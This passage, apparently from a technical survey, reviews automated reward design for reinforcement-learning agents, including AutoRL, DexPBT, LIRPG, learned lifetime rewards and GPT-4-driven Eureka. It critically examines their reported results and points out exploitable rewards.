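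*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) also found that time to learn is important. The paper compared selfish learners with learners that try to raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are nearly equal and to reduce the gap between them when they aren't. When cooperating cost a player 1 and gave the partner 2, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6% of runs. When one of them used the other rule instead, most runs ended in cooperation, because that learner found strategies that made cooperating the selfish partner's best response.

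McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete on individual payoff:

- With fewer than about 20 learning steps before selection, selfish learning won.
- With somewhat more, whichever rule was already common enough could win.
- After about 60 steps, the other rule took over even if it started with one agent in a thousand.

Both parts of the rule were necessary. Learners rewarded only for the total payoff were exploited, and those rewarded only for fairness reached equal but low payoffs. Selfish learning could still persist in some other games, such as those where selfish pairs already reach the highest average payoff.

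These findings probably don't carry over to individual reward networks in Cleanup, where agents meet four new players each episode and have no lasting partner to influence. McAvoy and colleagues also note that each player has less influence in larger groups. An agent can punish a free-rider by tagging it, but this lowers the tagger's own reward while the whole group benefits, so agents can free-ride by leaving the punishing to others.

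*Interactive Alignment* (2026) includes this problem in a model of how social preferences evolve, which aims to inform AI constitutions, the written principles that guide AI systems' behaviour. An agent's type is a string of bits. One bit makes it altruistic, the next makes it refuse to trade with partners who aren't, and each later bit makes it refuse partners who lack the previous bit. A final bit can make it refuse anyone whose string differs from its own. Mutation can produce selfish types, plain altruists and altruists who enforce altruism in others.

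### Social rewards that evolve without a fitness function

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulates agents that live, breed and die, as in Ackley and Littman's world. Prey eat food and predators eat prey. Nobody scores individuals or groups, and an agent's energy determines its chances of breeding and dying. Newborns learn to move from scratch, but they inherit four reward weights, with mutations: one each for eating, moving, seeing prey nearby and seeing predators nearby.

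In prey, a positive weight for seeing other prey acts as a social reward. The weight became positive in most of the five runs under default conditions, each lasting 10.24 million steps, or about 500 generations of prey. In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lived in larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The solitary lineage came to outnumber the other between 8 and 9 million steps.

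The surroundings affected the social reward too:

- With larger mouths, which make predators better hunters, prey evolved stronger social rewards and more fear.
- With less food, more prey found other prey unpleasant. There were also fewer predators, about 18 on average instead of 23, so a group may have offered less protection.
- With stationary pits in place of predators, the weight for seeing others was consistently negative.

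This is consistent with the payoff example, because a prey animal that likes company gets protection for itself. Its social reward can therefore spread even if the animal has no concern for others' welfare.

The predators faced a dilemma more like Harvest. When their mouths were large, the reward for eating became negative in most runs, which Kanagawa and Doya suggest may have made hunting more sustainable. In one run, the prey population collapsed, and the predators, which had strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey, died out after 2 million steps.

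The researchers excluded extinct populations from their comparisons. This removed one of six runs with large-mouthed predators and eight of thirteen in the setting with the most food, so the results for that setting describe only the minority of populations that survived.

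## Searching reward parameters with black-box optimizers and gradients

When an agent works alone and its task has a clear measure of success, a general-purpose optimizer can search for a reward without selection within a population. It proposes numbers for a reward formula, trains a new agent on each proposal and uses the scores to choose the next ones. This is called a black-box optimizer because it uses only the numbers it tried and their scores. In a second approach, the outer loop uses calculus to find which small change in the reward would have led to a better policy. This is possible because training turns a reward into a policy through a known series of updates.

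### AutoRL: a fixed template and a thousand agents

In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) used the first approach at Google to train a wheeled robot in simulation. The robot senses obstacles with a lidar, a laser that measures distances across a 220-degree arc, and controls its speed and turning rate. In the point-to-point task it drives to a goal several metres away, and in the path-following task it follows a series of waypoints through a building.

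The researchers wrote a reward template for each task and left the weights open. The point-to-point template has six terms:

| Term | Value at each step | Weight found |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | −0.446 |
| Goal distance | minus the distance to the goal | 0.333 |
| Collision | 1 if the robot hits something | −0.120 |
| Turning | minus the turning speed | 0.153 |
| Clearance | distance to the nearest obstacle | 0.671 |
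| Goal | 1 if the robot reaches the goal | 16.081 |

The fitness was much simpler: whether the robot reached the goal or, in path following, the share of waypoints it reached. The search had two phases:

1. AutoRL fixes the size of the agent's networks and trains 100 agents in parallel, each on random reward weights.
2. It scores each trained agent on the fitness. CMA-ES, one of the optimizers that Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba used, then proposes weights for the next agents, up to 1,000 in all.
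3. AutoRL keeps the reward whose agent scored highest and runs a second search, this time over the sizes of the network layers.

Chiang and colleagues split the search because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. The second phase ranks networks by how much of the newly found training reward they collect, not by the original fitness, so a flaw in the training reward could lead to a poor choice of network.

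Each agent trained for 5 million steps in about 12 hours, and training 1,000 agents took 12 days. On the training map, the point-to-point agent scored 0.90, compared with 0.54 for a hand-tuned agent. The gap was smaller in three larger buildings, where the point-to-point agent reached 89% of its goals and the hand-tuned agent reached 86.5%. In path following, the figures were 98.7% and 88.3%. The 23% and 26% gains that the paper highlights are over a classical planning method. The hand-tuned agents also drove worse than their success rates suggest, alternating between forward and reverse in a twirling motion even though the lidar can't see behind the robot.

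The reward found for point-to-point driving looks easy to exploit. A robot parked 2 metres from its goal and 2 metres from the nearest obstacle gains 1.34 for clearance at each step and loses 0.67 for distance and 0.45 for time, a net gain of 0.23. At five steps a second, 15 seconds of waiting would earn it more than the goal reward. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the robot has the same incentive to dither as in the corridor. The trained agents mostly drove to their goals anyway, probably because the training map had few such open spots or because inner-loop training never found the exploit. The outer loop therefore had no basis for rejecting the reward.

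The path-following search had a different weakness, because the optimizer could have raised its score by enlarging the radius within which a waypoint counts as reached. The search tuned this radius along with the spacing of the waypoints, and the fitness formula uses the same radius. The optimizer settled on a fairly strict 0.37 metres, and the agents' success in other buildings suggests that they had learned to follow paths. Chiang and colleagues found that agents learned the task well only after the search included both the radius and the spacing.

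### Tuning the reward or tuning the learner

An engineer could use the same amount of computation to tune the learning settings, such as the learning rate and the discount factor, instead of the reward. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) compared the two approaches on four simulated tasks, which involved a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to travel and a humanoid that has to stand up. They trained the agents with PPO, which learns from fresh experience and limits the size of each policy update, and with SAC, which reuses old experience and rewards some randomness in the agent's choices.

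The template came from the tasks' standard rewards, which reward achievement (speed or height) and survival and penalize effort and, in most of the tasks, hard impacts. AutoRL changed only the weights on these terms. Its optimizer this time was a Gaussian-process bandit, which uses finished trials to predict the fitness of untried weights and the uncertainty of each prediction, then tries weights with high predicted fitness or high uncertainty. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, each tested on 50 trajectories.

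With SAC, agents with searched rewards beat those with searched learning settings on all four tasks. With PPO, they did so only on the walker and the travelling humanoid. The largest gain was 489%, for the SAC humanoid scored on distance travelled. That number probably overstates the benefit, because the standard reward also counts staying alive and saving effort, while the search could shift the weights toward distance. Searched rewards won in the same cases when Faust and colleagues used the standard reward as the fitness, which is a fairer test.

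The searched weights for the travelling humanoid, with distance as the fitness, also depended heavily on the learning algorithm:

| Term | Weight with SAC | Weight with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.909 | 0.194 |
| Effort cost | 0.991 | 0.491 |
| Impact cost | 0.340 | 0.844 |
| Survival bonus | 0.060 | 0.047 |

Speed has 2.7 times the weight of impacts with SAC, but less than a quarter of their weight with PPO. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since each column comes from a single winning agent, but the difference also fits the definition of the reward design problem, in which the best reward depends on the learner. The survival bonus stayed small in both cases. A large one would reward a humanoid for standing still.

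*Evolving Rewards* leaves out tuning the reward and the hyperparameters together. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) argues for doing so because good hyperparameters are hard to find without an informative reward, and vice versa. The paper shows complex dependencies between the two in a simulated moon-landing task.

The choice of fitness made a large difference when training a humanoid to stand up. A yes-or-no score for reaching about 1.4 metres would have given zero to nearly every agent, including those that had learned to sit up or rise to one knee. Faust and colleagues therefore scored the height reached, and the resulting SAC agent rose steadily to just above kneeling height. When they used the standard reward as the fitness instead, the SAC agent stood up fully, but then fell and stood up again in a loop.

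### Evolved coefficients for robot hands

PBT can also set the coefficients in a reward template. *DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) used it to train simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands to pick up, throw and turn objects. Each agent had its own values for five reward coefficients and for learning settings such as the discount factor.

The template rewards moving the hand toward the object, then lifting the object, then bringing it to the target. The first and third stages give reward only when the hand or object gets closer than it has been before in that attempt. Moving back and forth therefore gets no reward, which removes the dithering problem before the search starts.

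The fitness is based on the number of successes in a row. To make learning easier, each agent starts with a loose tolerance of 7.5 centimetres, which tightens toward 1 centimetre as the agent improves. Counting successes alone would make agents with a loose tolerance look better than more advanced ones. Until an agent reaches the final tolerance, its score comes mostly from how far the tolerance has tightened, and after that from its successes.

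Every 20 million steps, the system ranked the agents. It let the top 30% continue unchanged, mutated the settings of the middle 40%, and replaced each of the bottom 30% with a copy of a top agent, mutating the copy's settings. A mutation changed each setting with probability 0.2, multiplying or dividing it by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5.

Petrenko and colleagues compared 8 agents trained with PBT to 8 independent PPO runs that used the same amount of computation. PBT did better on every task, and on three of them only PBT reached a non-trivial level. On the hardest one-armed task, none of the independent runs reached the final tolerance. Populations of 16 and 32 did better still, though those agents also trained for twice as long. This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' suspicion that their population of 16 soccer players was too small.

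How much the evolved rewards helped is less clear. The paper lists the coefficients of the best agent from one two-armed experiment:

| Coefficient | Start | End | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand to the object | 50 | 74.8 | 1.50 |
| Lifting | 20 | 22.1 | 1.11 |
| Bonus once lifted | 300 | 414.4 | 1.38 |
| Moving the object to the target | 200 | 263.5 | 1.32 |
| Bonus for success | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | 1.32 |

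All five reward coefficients grew, three of them by nearly the same factor. The training method normalizes returns, so multiplying every reward by 1.3 makes almost no difference to learning. The coefficients' relative sizes changed by at most about 16% from the hand-written ones, while the setting that limits the size of PPO's policy updates rose from 0.1 to 0.26. Most of PBT's advantage in this agent therefore probably came from copying good agents and from the learning settings. Testing PBT with fixed reward coefficients would settle the question, but Petrenko and colleagues didn't do this.

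### Differentiating through one policy update

Black-box search scores a reward with a single number for a whole run, which measures how well the reward worked but doesn't directly show which part to change. A meta-gradient gives this information for every reward parameter at once. Sorg and colleagues had already used gradients to improve rewards for agents that plan with a model. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) derived a version called LIRPG for agents that learn from experience.

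The agent has a policy with parameters θ and a reward network with parameters η. The task supplies an extrinsic reward, whose expected discounted total J is the fitness. The agent trains on the extrinsic reward plus λ times the output of the reward network, r_η. After taking action a in state s, it changes its policy according to

θ′ = θ + α G ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

where α is the step size and G is the discounted sum of training rewards that followed the action. If G is large, the action becomes more likely.

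The reward parameters η affect the new policy only through G, so differentiating the update gives

∇_η θ′ = αλ [Σ γᵏ ∇_η r_η(k)] ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

where r_η(k) is the network's reward k steps after the action. This is how the new policy would have changed with a slightly different reward. The chain rule connects it to the fitness:

∇_η J(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J(θ′) · ∇_η θ′

The first factor is the ordinary policy gradient for the extrinsic reward, taken at the new policy. Estimating it directly would require a second episode. LIRPG reuses the first episode and corrects for the fact that the old policy produced it:

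∇_θ′ J ≈ G_ex ∇_θ′ π_θ′(a|s) / π_θ(a|s)

where G_ex is the discounted extrinsic reward that followed the action. The outer loop then moves η a small step in the direction of ∇_η J, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and picks the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The right action earns an extrinsic reward of 1 plus a learned reward of η, and the wrong one earns nothing. The policy starts at θ = 0, where it picks at random and p changes with θ at a rate of 0.25. With a step size of 1, the expected update therefore moves θ to θ′ = 0.25(1 + η). With η = 0, θ′ is 0.25 and p rises to 0.562. There, p changes with θ′ at a rate of 0.246, and θ′ changes with η at a rate of 0.25. The meta-gradient, which is the rate at which p changes with η, is the product of these two rates, about 0.062. Raising η to 0.1 should therefore raise p by about 0.006, and computing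 p directly gives 0.568.

The formula also fails if the agent never receives any extrinsic reward, because G_ex is then zero throughout and the meta-gradient provides no information. For such sparse tasks, Devidze later developed a method in which the agent designs its own reward during training from a learned reward and an exploration bonus.

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, training for 50 million steps per run. Agents with learned rewards did better than the same agents without them on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. But the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of LIRPG's own settings per game and reported the best, while the plain agents kept their default settings. A simple bonus for staying alive was a stronger baseline and did better than LIRPG on two games.

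The researchers also tested LIRPG on five simulated bodies, delaying the extrinsic reward so that it arrived only every 20 steps. LIRPG, which they didn't tune for each body, improved results on four and worsened them on the ant. They then removed the extrinsic reward from the policy's training, so that it affected the agent only through the reward network. The agents did about as well as before on three bodies, better on one and worse on one.

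### Rewards that last a lifetime

LIRPG improves the reward for one agent on one task while that agent is learning, and each meta-gradient accounts for only the next update. Zheng and colleagues (2020) instead trained a reward network to be useful to many agents. Each agent starts with a random policy, gets a randomly drawn task and trains for a lifetime of many episodes. It learns only from the reward network, and fitness is the extrinsic reward it collects over its lifetime, as Singh and colleagues defined it.

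The reward network is recurrent, so it has a memory that the policy lacks. It receives the agent's entire history, including past episodes and their extrinsic rewards, so it can reward the same action differently depending on what has already happened.

An exact meta-gradient would have to trace every policy update in a lifetime, and there can be about 31,000 of them in the longest task. Zheng and colleagues instead traced five updates at a time and trained a second recurrent network to estimate the extrinsic reward in the rest of the lifetime. This estimate lets a reward get credit for effects beyond the five updates, but only as far as it is accurate.

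They tested the method on four small grid worlds, each designed to need a different kind of knowledge:

- *Empty Rooms*: an invisible goal stays in one place for the agent's whole life. The learned reward paid for visiting new places until the agent found the goal, then for returning to it. Standard novelty bonuses kept the agent exploring after it had found the goal.
- *Random ABC*: objects A, B and C have values that stay constant for a lifetime, and B is never worth having. The reward sent agents to A and C in the first episodes, then to the better of the two.
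- *Key-Box*: the agent must fetch a key before it can open any box. The reward paid for getting the key, which has no value in itself. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box.
- *Non-stationary ABC*: the values of A and C swap every 250 episodes. Shortly before a swap, the reward began to penalize the agent's current habit. The policy became more random, and the agent adapted faster when the values changed.

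Without the history as an input, the reward network did much worse. On the last three worlds, it also did worse when trained to maximize the reward per episode. Trying an uncertain object can lower the current episode's score, so an outer loop that optimizes only that score produces a reward function that discourages trying such objects.

Zheng and colleagues then tested the reward from Random ABC on kinds of agents it hadn't been trained with. Some had their movement controls reversed, some could also move diagonally, and some learned by Q-learning instead of the actor-critic method used to train the reward. The reward helped all of them. It depends on where the agent goes, not on which control it uses, so it still applied when the controls changed.

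The researchers compared this with two methods that transfer a policy. MAML learns starting parameters that adapt quickly to a new task, and RL² trains a recurrent policy over whole lifetimes. RL² performed better than the learned reward in the original setting because its agents already knew how to move, while each new agent trained with the learned reward had to learn from scratch. MAML and RL² both did poorly when the controls were reversed. The researchers describe their experiments as proofs of concept, and the transfer tests used a single room of 25 squares. In the humanoid experiments by Faust and colleagues, the best weights for two learning algorithms differed greatly, so easy transfer may depend on the task being this simple.

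### Cost, look-ahead and number of parameters

The four methods use different kinds of evidence to change the reward:

| Method | What the outer loop tunes | How far it looks before judging | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRL | 4 to 6 reward weights, plus a few distances | to the end of training | 1,000 full training runs |
| DexPBT | 5 coefficients and several learning settings | 20 million steps, or 50 million after a mutation | 8 to 32 parallel runs |
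| LIRPG | a reward network, about 1.7 million parameters for Atari | one policy update | one run, with extra computation at each update |
| Lifetime rewards | a recurrent reward network | five updates, plus an estimate of the rest of life | 200,000 reward updates, each averaged over 64 lifetimes |

The count of 1.7 million parameters follows from the layer sizes that Zheng and colleagues give. No black-box optimizer could tune that many parameters from 1,000 scores, so large reward networks practically require gradients or something close to them. But meta-gradients need a differentiable inner loop, while AutoRL needs only a final score and has six weights that people can read.

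AutoRL also avoids the bias that comes from judging rewards early in training. Faust and colleagues noticed that some of their best agents learned more slowly than the baselines and peaked very late in training. An outer loop that evaluated rewards after one or five updates might well have rejected these agents' rewards.

Evolution strategies are a compromise between the two approaches. They add random noise to all the reward parameters at once, run training with each noisy version, and average the noise, giving more weight to versions that scored well. This average estimates the gradient without differentiating through training, so the method can account for a whole training run, but it needs many runs.

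The best recent comparison of these options is for learning algorithms rather than rewards. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied learned replacements for parts of the inner loop, such as the policy update rule. They write that meta-gradients usually cover only a limited stretch of training, to keep the calculation stable, and that this biases the gradients. They also cite earlier work in which evolution often found better algorithms than meta-gradients did. Their own experiments don't test this directly, because they used meta-gradients for one kind of algorithm and evolution strategies for the others.

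Goldie and colleagues also had a language model propose algorithms as code. This method needed to test only tens of candidates, and for algorithms with few, easily explained inputs, its proposals often worked best in new environments. It failed badly on an optimizer with many unusual inputs, where evolved networks did much better, and it needed a good existing algorithm to start from. The researchers trained each algorithm with only one random seed to limit computation, so small differences between the methods mean little. The results may also differ for rewards than for update rules, because a language model can use its knowledge of a particular task when writing a reward for it.

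## Eureka: a language model that writes and revises reward code

AutoRL and DexPBT could change only the numbers in a reward template that people had written, so they could not add a term the agent needed if the template lacked it. Eureka has no template, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, writes the whole reward as a short Python program after reading a description of the task and part of the simulator's code. Eureka trains an agent on each of several such programs, scores the agents and passes the results to GPT-4, which writes a new batch. Ma and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results come from a model that is now several generations old.

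*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour et al., 2025) separates language models that write a reward function from those that score the agent's behaviour directly. A model that scores behaviour may have to run throughout training. Eureka calls GPT-4 only between training runs, and the simulator can then execute the resulting reward function millions of times.

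In the reward design problem, ℛ is now the set of programs that compute a reward from the environment's variables. The task is given as a sentence, such as an instruction to make the humanoid run as fast as possible.

### One round of the search

1. *Prompt.* GPT-4 receives the task description, general advice on writing rewards and the part of the environment's code that computes the agent's observations. A script extracts that part automatically, which keeps the prompt short. The extract leaves out the human-written reward.
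2. *Sample.* GPT-4 writes 16 programs independently. Each must return the total reward and the separate value of every component.
3. *Train.* For each program that runs, PPO trains one policy with the benchmark's own settings.
4. *Select.* The fitness function scores the policies, and Eureka picks the program behind the best one.
5. *Reflect.* Eureka turns the statistics from that program's training run into a text summary, called a reward reflection.
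6. *Revise.* GPT-4 receives the best program and its summary and writes 16 new versions.

The search runs for five rounds and restarts from scratch five times.

Sampling in batches protects the search from broken code. If 80% of the programs had a fatal bug, all the programs in a batch of 16 would fail about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶), compared with 41% for a batch of four. Ma and colleagues report that the first batch contained at least one working program in every environment they considered.

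Eureka runs five restarts of five rounds, with 16 programs per round, so it trains up to 400 policies per task. AutoRL trained up to 1,000. Each restart took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Because the search trains only one policy per program, a lucky run can make a mediocre reward score higher than a better one. For the final results, the researchers therefore trained five new policies on the winning reward.

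The only search history in GPT-4's prompt is the previous round's best program and the summary of its training. If the best program of round three is worse than that of round two, round four still starts from the weaker one. Eureka stores the better program separately and returns it at the end if nothing beats it. PBT keeps many reward settings at once, while each Eureka restart carries only one program forward from each round.

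### A reward for turning an object

In one example, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The fitness is the number of times in a row that the hand gets the object within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target. The table shows GPT-4's first reward and how GPT-4 revised it during the search. It changed a constant, rewrote a formula, added a component and gave each component a weight.

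| Component | First version | Revised version | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20d) | exp(−30d) | new constant |
| Fingertip distance | m | exp(−10m), limited to between 0 and 1 | new formula |
| Angular velocity | none | exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | new component |
| Total | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × angular velocity | new weights for the three components |

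Here d measures how far the object's orientation is from the target, m is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and ω is the object's rotation speed.

Raising the constant from 20 to 30 makes the rotation reward more demanding. For an object 60 degrees from the target, the reward falls from 0.26 to 0.13, while at 10 degrees it stays near 0.95. The new formula for fingertip distance corrects an error in the first version, which added m itself to the reward and so rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. AutoRL could have learned from its scores that the weight should be negative, if its template had included the term, but GPT-4 could also replace the formula.

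GPT-4 called the new component an angular velocity penalty, but its exponential shrinks as the object turns faster, so it penalizes slow rotation more than fast rotation, the opposite of what the name suggests. The hand loses 0.19 per step at a speed of 0.51, just above the threshold, but only 0.016 at a speed of 1 and almost nothing at 2. This might help a hand that has to reach one target after another.

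GPT-4 made the same mistake in another reward for the hand. The earlier version contained only the rotation component, and GPT-4 added a penalty that applies above a speed of 5 and fades by 95% before the speed reaches 5.3. The published score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 successes in a row. The gain is probably mostly luck, because the two rewards are almost identical outside that narrow band, each score came from one training run, and the second was the best of a batch of up to 16. Neither the selection step nor the summary would have revealed the mistake, because both use numbers from training and don't check whether a formula matches its name.

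### Reward reflection

Fitness alone doesn't show GPT-4 which part of a reward to change, so reward reflection adds the value of every component at ten points during training, along with its maximum, mean and minimum. The summary also includes the fitness and the length of the episodes. The prompt then gives GPT-4 three rules:

- If success stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward.
- If a component hardly changes during training, rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
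- If a component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

For example, GPT-4 used this information to revise rewards for a humanoid that had to run as fast as possible. One reward included a tracking component that stayed at 0 throughout training, so GPT-4 removed that component. The next version was the sum of exp(speed) and exp(torso height). During training, the speed component grew from about 1 to 204, while the height component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 then divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 inside the exponentials, which brought the two components much closer together, and added a penalty for energy use. The fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

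PBT mutates settings at random, whereas GPT-4 can trace a flat or oversized reward component to a particular line of code and change only that line. The prompt recommends exponential transformations, each with its own constant, which is why so many of Eureka's rewards look alike. Eureka needs no task-specific instructions, but it does get general guidance from experts on how to write a reward.

To measure the effect of reflection, Ma and colleagues removed everything from the summary except the fitness scores. The average normalized score on nine of the test tasks fell by 28.6%, and the loss was much larger on tasks with many variables. They averaged over restarts instead of using the best one, so the loss after choosing the best of five could be smaller.

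### Results on 29 tasks

All 29 tasks run in Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses graphics processors to run many copies of an environment at once. Nine come with the simulator and range from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a humanoid. The other twenty belong to Bi-DexHands, which *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced as a benchmark for learning algorithms. In these tasks, two five-fingered hands throw objects to each other, open bottles or stack blocks, and the agent sets 40 to 52 numbers at each step.

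Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, for a total of 24 of 29, or 83%. Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, but that figure includes any tasks on which it only matched them.

They also report an average normalized improvement of 52%. For each task, the normalized score is

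(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on the fitness function. A score of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the human reward. The 52% therefore corresponds to an average score of 1.52, not to success rates that are 52% higher. If the sparse reward succeeds 30% of the time, the human reward 40% and Eureka's 50%, Eureka scores 2. That counts as a 100% improvement, even though success rose by ten percentage points.

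On some tasks Eureka's normalized score was extremely high. One of its rewards for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. The researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, which keeps any one task from dominating the average. But a minority of tasks can still produce most of the reported average gain. For example, if eight tasks scored 3 and the other 21 exactly matched the human level, the average improvement would be 55%.

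The gains on the two-handed tasks are unlikely to be noise from individual training runs. Ma and colleagues calculated confidence intervals from 100 runs, five for each task, and found Eureka's advantage statistically significant. But these runs all used the final reward for each task, so they don't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the search.

Eureka also worked in a different simulator, MuJoCo, whose observation code looks very different. The researchers changed only one formatting instruction in the prompt. The humanoid ran at 7.68 with Eureka's reward and at 5.92 with the official human-written one.

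Eureka remains a standard baseline. *R²E* (2026) still tests new methods on the two-handed tasks. *RDA*, a later system meant to produce behaviour that closely follows the instruction, has a lower success rate than Eureka on some tasks.

### Free-form code against a template

Before Eureka, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to fill in a reward template. In its system, L2R, one call to GPT-4 turns the user's request into a structured description of the robot's movement, and a second converts that description into settings for a fixed list of reward terms, such as a target body height and the weight on reaching it. A planner then chooses the robot's actions in real time by looking ahead in simulation, so L2R doesn't train a policy. Yu and colleagues report that L2R reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks, while a system that combined prewritten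 skills managed 50%.

To compare L2R with Eureka, Ma and colleagues wrote new templates for their own tasks, using parts of the human rewards as terms where possible, and trained policies with PPO. L2R matched Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but did much worse on complex ones. Its reward for the running humanoid had three terms, for height, speed and direction, and the resulting policy got a normalized score of 0. On a task in which two hands pour from a kettle, its reward had six distance terms, and the policy succeeded 7% of the time.

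Eureka's larger total number of programs doesn't explain the gap, because Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both systems had produced 16 rewards per restart. However, the comparison used a reimplementation of L2R that gave every term the same weight, although L2R normally lets GPT-4 set the weights, and that replaced the planner with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that free-form code beats an equally weighted template under PPO, but it is weaker evidence about L2R as Yu and colleagues designed it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of manual engineering L2R needs makes a comparison difficult.

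### More rounds or more first attempts

Ma and colleagues tested whether Eureka's later rounds help only by giving GPT-4 more attempts. They had GPT-4 write 32 programs in a single round, the same number as in two ordinary rounds. On both groups of tasks, the best of the 32 did worse than Eureka after two rounds. Eureka's average performance also kept rising through the five rounds, from below the human level to above it.

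The researchers conclude that the evolutionary search is indispensable, but this test doesn't support so strong a claim. The full search uses 80 programs per restart, and they don't report how well 80 first attempts would do. Extra samples in one round also bring diminishing returns, so the gap could widen or shrink with a larger budget. Later researchers have questioned how much the rounds add.

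Replacing GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but Eureka still matched or beat the human rewards on most of the Isaac tasks and did comparably or better on the two-handed tasks. The quality of the model therefore mattered, but the method does not seem to have depended on the strongest model available in 2023.

### How strong was the human baseline?

Ma and colleagues describe the human rewards as expert work because the researchers who designed the tasks wrote them, but those researchers didn't necessarily optimize them heavily. Bi-DexHands exists to compare learning algorithms, so its rewards only have to be good enough for some algorithms to learn from. According to *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), they follow the same design principles on every task, combining the distance from the hands to the points they should grasp,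 the object's distance from its target and a penalty on the actions. Policies trained with the human reward for the kettle task succeeded only 11% of the time.

Eureka chose its rewards by the same fitness function that decided the final comparison. It trained up to 400 policies per task and could reject any reward that scored badly. The human reward designers may have tuned their rewards by watching success rates, but they did not run a comparable search. Choosing rewards by fitness is legitimate, since maximizing fitness is the stated goal, but the comparison can't separate the quality of GPT-4's ideas from the benefit of hundreds of tests. The experiments lack a useful control, which would have been to spend 400 training runs tuning the weights in each human reward, as AutoRL did with its templates.

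The PPO settings favour the human-written rewards because they were tuned to make those rewards work, and Eureka had to use the same settings. Faust and colleagues found that the best reward weights can differ greatly between learning algorithms, so this could be a real handicap. The search reduces the handicap because Eureka trained every candidate under these settings and so selected rewards that worked well with them. Ma and colleagues still observe that learning curves on the two-handed tasks were less smooth with Eureka's rewards, and they suspect that the settings are the cause.

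Uneven learning curves may even have raised Eureka's final scores. Each of the five final runs was scored by its best result among ten checkpoints, which helps a policy that alternates between good and bad results more than one that improves steadily. The same rule applied to every method, however.

GPT-4 might also have seen rewards for similar tasks in its training data. Both benchmarks appeared around or after its cut-off date of September 2021, so it probably knew little about these particular versions. But the ant, the humanoid and the pole on a cart are much older test problems, and example rewards for them were easy to find. Simple copying is still an unlikely explanation, because Eureka's rewards were mostly weakly correlated with the human ones and its gains were larger on the newer two-handed tasks. Eureka also improved the human rewards when the search started from them.

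In 2023, GPT-4 and a few hundred training runs could usually match or beat the rewards that came with these benchmarks. This does not establish human-level reward design, since it is unknown how Eureka would compare with an expert who had the same computing budget.

### Pen spinning

Ma and colleagues also tried a task for which the benchmark had no reward, spinning a pen in a simulated hand. They trained the policy in two stages. In the first, Eureka found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and the researchers trained a policy with it. In the second, they continued training that policy with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that together form one spin. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither the first-stage policy nor a policy trained on the spinning sequence from scratch could complete one cycle.

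People supplied the two-stage plan and the sequence of orientations, and both were essential. The experiment shows that one Eureka reward can support learning a difficult skill when someone arranges the training well. The researchers say that manual reward engineering had not achieved this before, but they did not train a hand on a human-written reward for comparison.

NVIDIA announced that the hand had learned to spin a pen as well as a human can. The experiment compares the policy with the two other training schemes, not with people, and the hand exists only in simulation.

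### A runner trained from written feedback

For the humanoid, fitness is simply how fast it moves toward its target. To find out whether a person could guide the search without this score, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with written comments. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and a person responded to the result:

| Round | What the reward produced | What the person asked for |
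|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward squat jumps | running |
| 2 | alternating legs with the torso very low, like a duck | a more upright run |
| 3 | hopping on one foot | an upright run |
| 4 | GPT-4 had dropped its penalty for a low torso | put the penalty back |
| 5 | the final runner | nothing further |

The researchers kept the comments as colloquial as possible so that a user wouldn't need expertise. Three of the four comments describe only behaviour that anyone could see, but the fourth requires reading the code because it concerns a penalty that had disappeared between versions.

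Watching the runner wouldn't have exposed every problem. In round two, GPT-4 added a penalty for having both feet off the ground. But judging by the environment's published code, the two observations the penalty uses are forces on joints and have nothing to do with the feet. The later rewards kept this faulty line, but the gait still improved, presumably because of other terms, such as those for torso height and posture.

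The researchers then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of this runner and one of the best runner from the ordinary search. Fifteen preferred the runner trained from comments, although it was about 26% slower (5.58 versus 7.53). If the students had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The researchers describe the slower gait as safer and more stable, but the students only said which video they preferred.

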